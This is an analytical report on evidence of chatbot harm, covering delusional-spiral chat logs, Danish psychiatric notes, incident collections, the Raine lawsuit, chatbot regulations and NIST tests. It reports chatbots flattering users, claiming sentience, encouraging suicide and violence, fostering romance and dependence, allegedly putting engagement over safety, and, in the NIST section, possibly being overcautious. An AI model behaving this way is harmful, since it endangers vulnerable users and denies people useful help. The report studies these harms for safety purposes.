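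The simulation ends after one new reply. In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but those estimates were of how often single replies break a rule. If GPT-5.4 took over Martin's conversation in the fifth week, it would start from four weeks of messages in which an older model had taken his side. The simulation could show whether GPT-5.4 asks about his sister's point of view, but not whether Martin would answer, ignore the question or switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

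Nor would a perfect forecast have shown whether the replies that encouraged emotional reliance made any user more dependent on ChatGPT.

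## Records of people who were harmed

Usage logs and forecasts start with what a model writes and rarely show what happened to the person who read it. Researchers can also start with people who were harmed and work back through their conversations, medical notes and court documents.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user's false beliefs grow, often with the chatbot's encouragement. Their Stanford-led paper, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, was published in March 2026 and analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Mehta and colleagues fitted their model of mutual influence to logs from the same project, and Moore later led the work on the DelusionEval test.

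Some participants answered an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, which the researchers advertised on a social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Several participants had already told their stories to journalists, who corroborated the events. All 19 logs contain delusions because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of them. They also left out logs that were not in English or that their software could not read.

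The logs cover far more use than any trial. They contain 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages, and the 11 logs with usable dates each span between 346 and 1,006 days. The model was GPT-4o in 81 per cent of the cases where the researchers could identify it, and GPT-5 in about 12 per cent. They had too little data to compare the two, though GPT-5's replies also flattered users and took part in delusions.

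Several of the spirals began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. A third was discussing physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One participant, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

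A tester who opens with an obviously delusional message skips the weeks in which the belief formed, just as a tester who opened with Martin's angriest message would skip his request for help with an email.

### How far to trust the labels

Five of the researchers read three complete logs and samples of the rest, and the team settled on 28 codes. Each code describes one thing a message does, such as claiming that the chatbot is sentient or expressing loneliness. The team then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. They usually counted a score of 7 or more as a match, but required 9 for the codes about harm.

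To check the labels, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. The model agreed with the majority 77.9 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.566 against the human majority, and the humans scored 0.613 among themselves. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how hard these judgements are.

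However, most of the model's mistakes were applying a code where the human majority did not. Of the 560 messages, 280 were chosen at random, and among these the model applied the code in question 49 times, while the human majority applied it 25 times. Averaged over all the codes, the model may be marking about twice as many messages as people would. The error also varies widely between codes. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own abilities, agreement was 0.08, barely better than chance. The researchers recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to pick out messages for a person to read.

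### What the users and chatbots wrote

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and at least once in every log but one. All 19 users wrote as though the chatbot were sentient.

Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages. A chart in the same paper shows more than 70 per cent, perhaps because it gives each participant equal weight. One person's log accounts for 31 per cent of all messages, so an overall percentage depends heavily on how that person's chatbot behaved.

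Sycophancy is also a broad category here. It includes restating what the user has just said, which any good listener sometimes does and the chatbots did in 36.3 per cent of their messages. It also includes attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, which is more worrying and happened in 37.5 per cent of messages. The chatbots often did both, repeating an idea in more impressive language and then telling the user how important it was.

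Nobody has published the same 28 percentages for people who came to no harm, and without them it is hard to say which behaviours are dangerous. The risk to someone who sees a chatbot claim to be sentient is

P(harm | claim) = P(claim | harm) × P(harm) / P(claim)

The logs provide only the first term on the right, 18 out of 19. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 goes through a spiral like these. If a tenth of all users see such a claim, the risk among them is about 1 in 1,000. If only a hundredth see one, it is about 1 in 100. The 19 logs would be the same in both cases. Researchers could better estimate how many users see such claims by running the tool on logs donated by ordinary users, but the result would still show only an association.

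The team checked the messages about suicide and violence more carefully. Two researchers read every message that the model had marked as expressing such thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 about suicide or self-harm and 82 of the 133 about violence towards others. The table shows how often each kind of reply followed these messages.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
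|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

According to one passage in the paper, the chatbots encouraged violence in 17 per cent of cases. This is probably a mistake, because the introduction also gives the figure as a third, and in the chart 16.7 per cent is the figure for *discouraging* violence.

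The percentages represent only about seven cases of encouraging self-harm and 27 of encouraging violence, probably from just some of the 19 people. They are still alarming, because the users' statements in these cases should have been the easiest for a safeguard to detect. The researchers used strict criteria for marking a message, so people who hinted at suicide or used a euphemism may not be in the count, and nobody knows how the chatbots answered them.

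Many participants went through repeated crises while talking to the chatbot. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that a hotline number may not be enough for everyone, and suggest that trained responders could step into flagged conversations. The logs can't show how many people a hotline helped, since someone who called a hotline and recovered would have had less reason to join the study.

### Romance, claims of sentience and long conversations

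The researchers also used a regression to predict how many more messages would follow each message in a conversation, depending on whether that message carried a given code. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued more than 50 per cent longer.

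Romance and claims of sentience could either promote heavy use or result from it. The paper's abstract leaves both possibilities open, but its conclusion makes the stronger claim that such themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

The regression cannot separate these explanations, partly because it accounts for a message's position by comparing messages at the same relative point in their conversations, such as halfway through. At any such point, the number of messages remaining is a fixed fraction of the conversation's length, so messages with more to follow are in longer conversations.

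Suppose a chatbot always turns romantic at the 50th message, perhaps because its safety training becomes less effective, and this has no effect on how long people stay. Halfway through a 40-message conversation, the chatbot has not yet turned romantic, and 20 messages remain. Halfway through a 400-message conversation, it has, and 200 remain. The regression would find that romance predicts a much longer continuation, even though the romance was a result of the conversation's length.

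A user's loneliness could also explain both the romance and the length of the conversation. The statistics on the order of messages have the same weakness. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This is good evidence that the chatbots went along with romance, but it does not show that they made anyone stay longer.

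The direction of causation matters because the remedies differ. If claims of love hold people in a conversation, training the model not to make them should shorten the spirals. If long conversations weaken the model's safeguards, the developer needs safeguards that last and tests that run for hundreds of messages. A developer could find out which is happening by removing such claims for a random half of users and comparing how long the two groups talk. This would be easier to justify than most experiments on vulnerable people, because many experts already recommend the change. Moore and colleagues would go further and stop general-purpose chatbots from expressing romantic or platonic attachment at all, even in fiction. One of their participants started by using the chatbot to write stories and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

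### Psychiatric notes and other clinical records

The chat logs did not include diagnoses or any record of the users' later health. Medical notes describe a patient's condition as a clinician saw it but contain very little of what the chatbot wrote.

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region for 22 spellings of "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The records contained about 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. For 38 patients, they judged the notes compatible with potentially harmful consequences of using a chatbot, most commonly a worsening of delusions (11 cases).

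The 38 patients are 0.07 per cent of all the patients the services saw. The rate of harm among chatbot users could be higher, because most of the services' patients may never have used a chatbot. If a tenth of them had, the 38 cases would be 0.7 per cent of users. The search could find only cases that a patient had mentioned and staff had written down, and it would probably have missed any note that referred only to "the AI".

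Such notes became more common over the period. Østergaard told NR Times that part of the increase was probably due to staff becoming more aware of the technology, and that the team was seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right that cases are missing, but some of the 38 may not belong in the count. A patient may use a chatbot more because their illness is getting worse, and a doctor who hears about both could reasonably record a connection that isn't there. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots, and clinicians to ask patients about using them. That seems sensible even if only some of the cases are real, because asking takes little effort.

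Few other health services have published anything similar. In April 2026 the computer scientist Ehud Reiter asked on social media and by email for data on real harm to people who consult chatbots about their health. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, he sorted what he received into incident reports, clinical trials and data from health providers. He left out studies with pretend patients, such as the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

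The Danish study was Reiter's main example of data from a health provider. He gives its size as 1.5 million people, but the notes came from 53,974 patients. His statement that harm affected fewer than 0.1 per cent of patients is correct when calculated from the smaller number.

His one example of a trial with real patients was reassuring but limited. Brodeur and colleagues had 100 people use a Google medical chatbot a few days before an appointment, while a doctor watched and could stop the session. The doctors stopped no sessions, but in three cases they gave the patient extra safety information or corrected a minor invention by the chatbot. With only 100 sessions, this result gives 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate of stopped sessions is below about 3 per cent. The trial also tested a supervised medical tool that people used before seeing a doctor, so it is weak evidence about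 people who use a general chatbot alone.

Reiter concludes that health chatbots are usually safe but harm a few people, especially those with mental health problems. His evidence supports the claim about harm better than the claim about safety. A few dozen documented cases are enough to show that harm can occur, but whether chatbots are usually safe depends on what happens to the many users nobody has followed.

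### Public incidents and the filters that might have stopped them

Anyone can send a report to the incident collections that Reiter lists, including the Human Line Project's stories and the much larger AI Incident Database. Governments don't require such reports, and most people have never heard of these sites, so coverage is uneven.

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) used public incidents to test safeguards. All four researchers work at Giskard, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and the news, and kept 68 conversations with text chatbots for which credible evidence and most of the exact wording were public. They also wrote a version of each conversation in which the chatbot behaves properly.

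The collection covers harm to the organisation that runs the chatbot. Damage to its reputation was the main harm in almost 90 per cent of the incidents, and legal liability was the main harm in most of the others. The most common fault, found in more than a third of incidents, was invented or false information. The researchers attributed 76 per cent of incidents to flaws in the model, 15 per cent to deliberate abuse by users and 9 per cent to technical faults. The organisation changed nothing after 69 per cent of the incidents.

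The collection included a harm to a user only if it also embarrassed or endangered a company and somebody published the conversation, so public incidents over-represent failures that look absurd in a screenshot. One of the ten categories, for chatbots that misguide vulnerable people, covers cases like those in the Stanford logs. But the collection would never include someone who quietly stops speaking to his sister, as Martin did, or a spiral of 5,000 messages that the user still believes in.

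Le Jeune and colleagues then tested how many of the incidents a moderation filter would have caught. They ran ten commercial and specialised systems on both versions of each conversation, because a filter that flags everything would catch every incident but be useless. They also tried three general language models in the same role. They replayed the conversation turn by turn for systems that could follow a whole conversation. If a system could read only single messages, they counted an unsafe conversation as caught when the system flagged any of its messages, including the user's.

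The study found a significant gap between what moderation filters catch and what went wrong in practice. The scoring makes this more convincing because it gave the simpler filters credit for flagging a user's question even when they would have let the chatbot's harmful answer through. The gap is partly unsurprising, since companies build most moderation filters to recognise hate, violence or sexual content, and a false statement about a refund policy contains none of these. With only 68 incidents, a filter that caught half of them could have a true detection rate of about 38 to 62 per cent, so the collection is better for finding the kinds of harm that filters miss than for ranking products.

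The test suggests why a filter might also fail to stop a delusional spiral. A message telling someone that their theory will change physics is false and flattering, but it contains nothing that most filters check for. A filter that checks one message at a time also cannot detect that this message is the 400th of its kind.

### The Raine case

Lawsuits can reveal records that researchers and journalists could not get. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company.

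The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and systematically isolated him from the people close to him. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put continued engagement ahead of his safety. If that is true, a test of the detector alone would have given a good result, because the failure was in how the product responded after detection.

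OpenAI replied in a court filing that November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what should become public. The Decoder reported that the family's lawyer maintains OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

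No court appears to have made a finding about what caused the death. In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raine family opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took charge of the group. The lawyers' request for the grouping discussed eight cases, five of them about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In mid-October 2026, lawyers filed four more private suits that they expected to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI separately in the same week.

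Even without a ruling, the filings show that a count of good replies reveals little about long use. Both sides could be right about the transcripts, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times over several months and still write dangerous things in between. A grader who checked only whether replies to explicit distress mentioned support would have passed it every time. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. To judge this conversation, one would have to read the transcripts in order.

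The lawyers who asked for the cases to be grouped similarly allege that ChatGPT fostered dependence through its memory, human-like manner, flattery and replies meant to prolong conversations. A test of single replies would barely detect most of these features. The allegations remain unproven, and the lawyers wrote them to persuade a judge.

To reach a verdict, a jury decides whether the evidence makes a claim more likely than not under the law on defective products, which is a different standard from a scientist's. A settlement would produce no finding. In an earlier suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, the judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, which meant only that the family could try to prove them. The evidence might be the most useful result for researchers, if courts make complete transcripts and internal test results public.

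### Caused, worsened or accompanied

The dispute in the Raine case applies to every record of a harmed person. The chatbot may have *caused* a crisis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, *worsened* an existing illness, or only *accompanied* an illness that would have taken the same course without it.

Delusions have long involved machines. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires. Someone who would once have had such beliefs about a radio may now have them about ChatGPT, in which case the chatbot is the subject of the delusion but not the cause of the illness. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, can reply to the person and call their theory brilliant, so chatbots could plausibly worsen some delusions. The loop that Mehta and colleagues measured is consistent with this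 explanation but doesn't prove it.

The Danish notes come from people in contact with psychiatric services, so they mostly concern the worsening of an existing illness. The Stanford logs could include cases of every kind. Some participants mentioned earlier diagnoses and one discussed using a hallucinogenic drug, but most participants' medical histories are unknown. Moore and colleagues also cite a case report by Pierre and colleagues of a patient whose psychosis was new. Such a case is the best candidate for psychosis caused by using a language model, but psychosis often begins without any obvious trigger, and we can't tell from a single case what would have happened without the model.

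If Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, as OpenAI states, the chatbot did not start them, but it could still have made them more or less dangerous. People with such a history are among those who most need safeguards. OpenAI can expect to have them as users, since it estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

To judge whether a drug made a patient ill, doctors can check whether the symptoms ease when the patient stops taking it and return if the patient starts again. Researchers could look for the same pattern in chatbot use if patients agreed to link their dated chat logs to their medical records. They could then see whether the first symptoms appeared before or after heavy use began, and whether people recovered after they stopped. Some people would have stopped because they were already getting better, so this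 would be weaker evidence than an experiment. It would still add to what the Stanford and Danish teams found, since neither had both kinds of record for the same person.

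## What compliance checks and required reports measure

Court cases and medical notes describe harm to one person at a time, after it has happened. Several governments now require companies to test their chatbots, provide certain safeguards or report on how they use them. A compliance check tests whether a company has met such a rule. Its scope depends on whether the rule calls for evidence about the model, the finished product, people's conversations with it, or what happens to those people afterwards.

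### Europe's rules for models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from the products that companies build on them. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include a death or serious harm to health that an AI system caused directly or indirectly.

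A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. The advice that turned Martin against his sister doesn't fit that definition, because nobody planned it and it reached only him. Companies are also supposed to look for other risks, including risks to public health, but they have much more discretion there, so a company could follow the code carefully without ever testing for what happened to Martin.

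The code also suggests collecting feedback from users after release and analysing logs in ways that protect their privacy. Signatories must report a death within 10 days and serious harm to physical or mental health within 15, counting from when they learn that their model may have played a part. These reports cover user outcomes, but only those a company hears about. OpenAI knows about the families who sue it, for example, but has no way of knowing about a psychiatric patient in Denmark whose doctor mentions ChatGPT in a medical note.

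### Questions from the Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots, particularly on children, before and after release. It also asked how the companies make money from engagement, and the answers might reveal pressures like those that favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

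These questions come closer to user outcomes than most of the rules do. However, the FTC issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders set no standard for testing, so a company that had never followed up with any of its users could comply by saying so.

### Crisis lines and yearly counts

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a companion must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. Another section, *Notifications* (2026), requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to *New York's AI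 Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* (Mitrani, 2025). The law does not require companies to report how often they detect a crisis or what happens next.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, requires companies to have a crisis protocol. From July 2027, they must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report containing only the number of times they referred users to a crisis service and a description of their protocols. The law also requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but the results don't go into the report.

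The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) analyzes an earlier draft of the bill, as it stood that July. That draft would have required companies to report two more counts each year: how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. It would also have required independent auditors to check companies' compliance. TechNet, a trade group, objected that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users.

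By September, lawmakers had replaced the two counts with the number of referrals and the audits with self-reporting, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and warned that the bill would give users "a false sense of protection".

The missing counts would have let readers compare referrals with the number of cases detected. Suppose two companies each report 50,000 referrals, but one detected 50,000 suicidal messages and the other 200,000. Under the July draft, readers would have seen that the second company responded to only a quarter of the cases it found. Neither version would have revealed the suicidal messages that the companies' detectors missed.

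### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for children with much stricter ones. Lawmakers named the new act, SB 1119, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

Most of the duties begin in July 2027. Before a company offers children a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, it must assess the risks to them. The assessment must summarise "any evaluation of each covered harm", according to the official digest (California Legislature, *SB 1119*, 2026). In the version lawmakers debated in July, covered harms included severe and foreseeable psychological harm to a child (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026).

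This could bring user outcomes into testing before release. But the word "any" leaves it unclear whether a company must evaluate every harm or only summarise the evaluations it has chosen to run. A company might also try to satisfy the rule by grading conversations with simulated children, which would leave the effect on real children unknown.

The act does require one test with children. Companies must try out their interface on a representative sample of children and parents by January 2028 and every two years after that, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). The test establishes whether families can find, understand and use the safety features, but not whether those features help the child. For example, a parent might easily find a time limit that does nothing for the child's loneliness.

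The enacted law also restores independent audits, with the first due by January 2029. The lead auditor must certify, under penalty of perjury, whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with the act. An auditor could truthfully certify that it has even if the chatbot's users were getting worse. The company publishes only a high-level summary, and any full report that the attorney general obtains stays confidential. The July version would have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data and directed companies to consider "empirical data from actual use" in their risk assessments, but the digest of the enacted law mentions neither provision.

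The table shows what evidence each set of rules calls for.

| Rules | Model | Product | Conversations | User outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Evaluations and adversarial tests | Some monitoring after release | Log analysis suggested | Serious incidents the company learns of |
| FTC orders | None | How companies design and approve characters | How companies monitor use | How companies measure negative effects, if they do |
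| New York's law | None | Crisis protocol and notices | None | None |
| SB 243 | None | Crisis protocol and notices | Yearly number of crisis referrals | None |
| Adam's Law | None | Risk assessment, interface test and audit | Records kept after a known death or serious self-harm | Any evaluations of covered harms, and incident reports |

No rule in the table requires a company to compare its users with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. Courts may still have to consider that comparison. According to Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (2026), a family can sue under Adam's Law only if a violation caused actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which the act does not define.

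### A product that passes

Suppose that 10,000 Californians each tell a companion app about suicidal thoughts four times during 2027. The app recognises every message and displays a crisis line number in response. The company complies with SB 243 by publishing its protocol, showing every notice on time and reporting 40,000 referrals.

Perhaps 300 of these people called the crisis line, and a month later 2,000 felt better and 500 felt much worse. The company doesn't have to find out, and its report would be the same whatever the numbers were.

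Now suppose the company releases a new version that ends the conversation after showing the phone number, whereas the old one kept talking and encouraged the person to call. If this leaves people more desperate and they return in crisis six times instead of four, the company will report 60,000 referrals, which could make it look more diligent. If the change helps and they return only twice, it will report 20,000. It would also report 20,000 if people still returned four times but its detector had started to miss half of the messages, so nobody could tell from the count whether the change had helped.

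How a chatbot ends such a conversation may matter a lot. Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, point out that people who stop psychotherapy early tend to do worse, and that a sudden disconnection can interrupt a crisis line's work. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

The company could learn more with little effort by recording whether people tapped the crisis line's number and asking them the next day whether they had spoken to anyone. But a tap doesn't show that someone made a call, and only people who return to the app can answer the question. The company could check this better by randomly assigning users to one of two lawful ways of presenting the crisis line and comparing what they do next. Everyone would still receive the help that the law requires.

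### NIST's tests with ordinary users

Through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine tests of a chatbot with evidence from people using it. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of evaluation. Model testing uses fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people normally use it. ARIA is a research programme and does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

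Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were deliberately harmless. Users asked about a television series without wanting spoilers, planned a meal that suited their diet, or planned a trip. Spoilers stood in for information that a chatbot should withhold, such as private or dangerous material.

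Annotators then read 508 conversations and judged, among other things, whether the chatbot had broken its rules by revealing something forbidden or withholding something permitted. Field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The table gives the scores NIST (2025) published for three applications. Each application had a different task, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

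| Application | Fixed prompts (annotators) | Red teaming (annotators) | Field test (annotators) | Field test (users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

The fixed prompts alone made the trip planner look much safer than it was in ordinary use and the meal planner look much riskier. This may be partly because there were so few prompts. The meal planner had eight, including one that asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", so a couple of bad answers could raise its score a lot.

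The television chatbot got its worst results from its own users, who reported no spoilers but gave middling ratings for how helpful, complete and satisfying its answers were. An overcautious chatbot would produce this pattern. The users might also have missed some spoilers, since someone who hasn't seen a series can't always tell what gives away the plot. Questionnaires can similarly miss false beliefs that a chatbot gives people, because those people may not know the beliefs are false.

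The annotators' judgements were uncertain too. When asked whether a chatbot had broken its rules, they gave 630 clear answers, of which 29 per cent were yes. In a calibrated set of 267, 18 per cent were yes.

NIST designed field testing to help show whether, how often and for whom an interaction had a good or bad effect. The pilot did not measure these effects. People answered a questionnaire about how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked later whether they had cooked it or whether it had made anyone with an allergy ill. To measure those outcomes, NIST would have to contact the same people again. The pilot does show that an evaluator can run all three kinds of test on the same product and that the results can conflict.

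### How regulators monitor medicines

Drug regulators have long assumed that trials before approval will miss rare harms. The vaccine RotaShield went on sale in the United States in 1998 after trials that included about 10,000 vaccinated infants. Over the next ten months, a national reporting system received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel. Some infants develop this condition without any vaccine, so the reports did not prove that RotaShield caused the cases.

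The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. Researchers compared infants who had the condition with similar infants who did not, and found that the vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew it in 1999.

The first reports were useful because people could submit a suspicion without having to prove it. California plans something similar for chatbots. Under Adam's Law, companies must accept incident reports from the public, and the attorney general must set up a separate reporting system by January 2028.

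An investigator who does not know how many people use each chatbot could still compare the kinds of reports each one receives. Suppose 30 of 200 reports about one chatbot (15 per cent) mention delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about all the others (5 per cent). This threefold difference would justify a closer look, but it would not be enough to blame the chatbot, because one widely read news story could have prompted people to report similar cases.

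Investigating further is harder for chatbots than it was for RotaShield. Medical records showed which infants had received the vaccine and when, but a doctor rarely knows whether a patient uses a chatbot, which version they use, or for how long each day. Vaccines also go through trials with a comparison group before approval, so regulators already have an estimate of their benefits. Most chatbots have had no such trial, so nobody knows how much benefit a restriction might take away.

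### Linking conversations to health records

Morrin and colleagues propose a way to collect some of the missing information. Clinicians would file a short report whenever they suspected a chatbot had contributed to a patient's illness, and invite the patient to donate the conversations. With the patient's consent, researchers would link these to later events in the health record, such as hospital admissions, detention under mental health law, changes of medication and self-harm.

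Østergaard, one of the five researchers, took part in the Danish search of psychiatric notes. The proposal would give researchers both medical records and chat logs for the same person, a combination that neither the Danish nor the Stanford team had.

Morrin and colleagues also want researchers to question people soon after a conversation. The researchers would ask people how certain they are of their view, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are, how strongly they want to continue, and later how they slept. The transcript alone can mislead because two people may write similar things in very different states of mind. Morrin and colleagues add that the psychiatric patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

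In their article, they argue for a programme that does not yet exist, so there are no results. They hope it will replace anecdotes with "denominators and effect sizes". Clinicians' reports could not do this alone, because they start with people who are already ill, and a denominator must also include chatbot users who stay well. If 1 user in 10,000 had a serious crisis each year, researchers who followed 100,000 volunteers for a year would expect only about 10 cases.

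Drug safety researchers can work with fewer people by comparing each patient with themselves at other times. Suppose 60 patients donate two years of dated chatbot conversations. Each was admitted to hospital once in that time and used a chatbot heavily in a tenth of the weeks. If admissions had nothing to do with heavy use, about six of them should fall in weeks of heavy use. If 20 did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Lasting differences between patients, such as a family history of psychosis, could not explain the result either. Researchers would still need to find out whether the heavy use or the illness came first.

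Morrin and colleagues suggest that the programme could also supply volunteers for low-risk, supervised experiments that vary how much a chatbot flatters people or how it ends a difficult conversation.

### Privacy, cost and the risk of looking

Transcripts linked to psychiatric records are extremely sensitive. SB 243 protects privacy by banning identifiers from companies' reports, but without them nobody can find out what happened to the people counted. Morrin and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, storing identities separately, and letting only approved researchers work with the data in a secure environment. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a transcript may also describe relatives who never agreed to take part. People who consent may also differ from those who refuse. For example, someone who believes a chatbot is their only friend might be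 especially unwilling to share the conversations.

TechNet's objection about cost is stronger for audits than for counts. A company that already detects suicidal messages in order to respond to them could count them at little extra cost, and the Office of Suicide Prevention expected to handle the reports with its existing staff. Until 2032, Adam's Law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from having to submit an audit summary to the attorney general or publish one. The exemption does little to reduce the cost of the audit, and it may keep the public from learning the results for companion apps whose users are lonelier than most.

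Businesses also object that harm is hard to define and attribute. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) described defining harm as one of the most important and difficult tasks in the bill. This difficulty is a good reason not to fine a company over a single report, but a weaker reason not to collect reports, since RotaShield's risk came to light through cases that nobody could confidently attribute to the vaccine at first.

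Reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking carefully for harm. Suppose one company's users have 1,000 crises and its detector finds 900, while a competitor's users have 2,000 and its detector finds 100. If both publish what they find, the first will appear nine times as dangerous, although its users had half as many crises. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to look less carefully. Adam's Law can add to this pressure because it requires a company to preserve conversations for at least three years if it knows they led to a child's death or serious self-harm. A company that never finds out has less to preserve and less to explain in court.

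Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring every company to run its detector on the same set of labelled conversations and publish the share of cases it missed. Readers could then correct the reported counts. Correcting for the first company's 10 per cent miss rate would raise its count from 900 to 1,000, and correcting for the competitor's 95 per cent miss rate would raise its count from 100 to 2,000. The correction would be less exact in practice, because detectors also raise false alarms and real users may express themselves differently from the people in the test conversations.

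California has already taken a similar step on age. SB 243 protected only users whom a company knew to be children, and the Tech Oversight Project complained that companies could easily ignore it. Adam's Law requires companies to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, so they can no longer avoid the duty by not checking how old users are.
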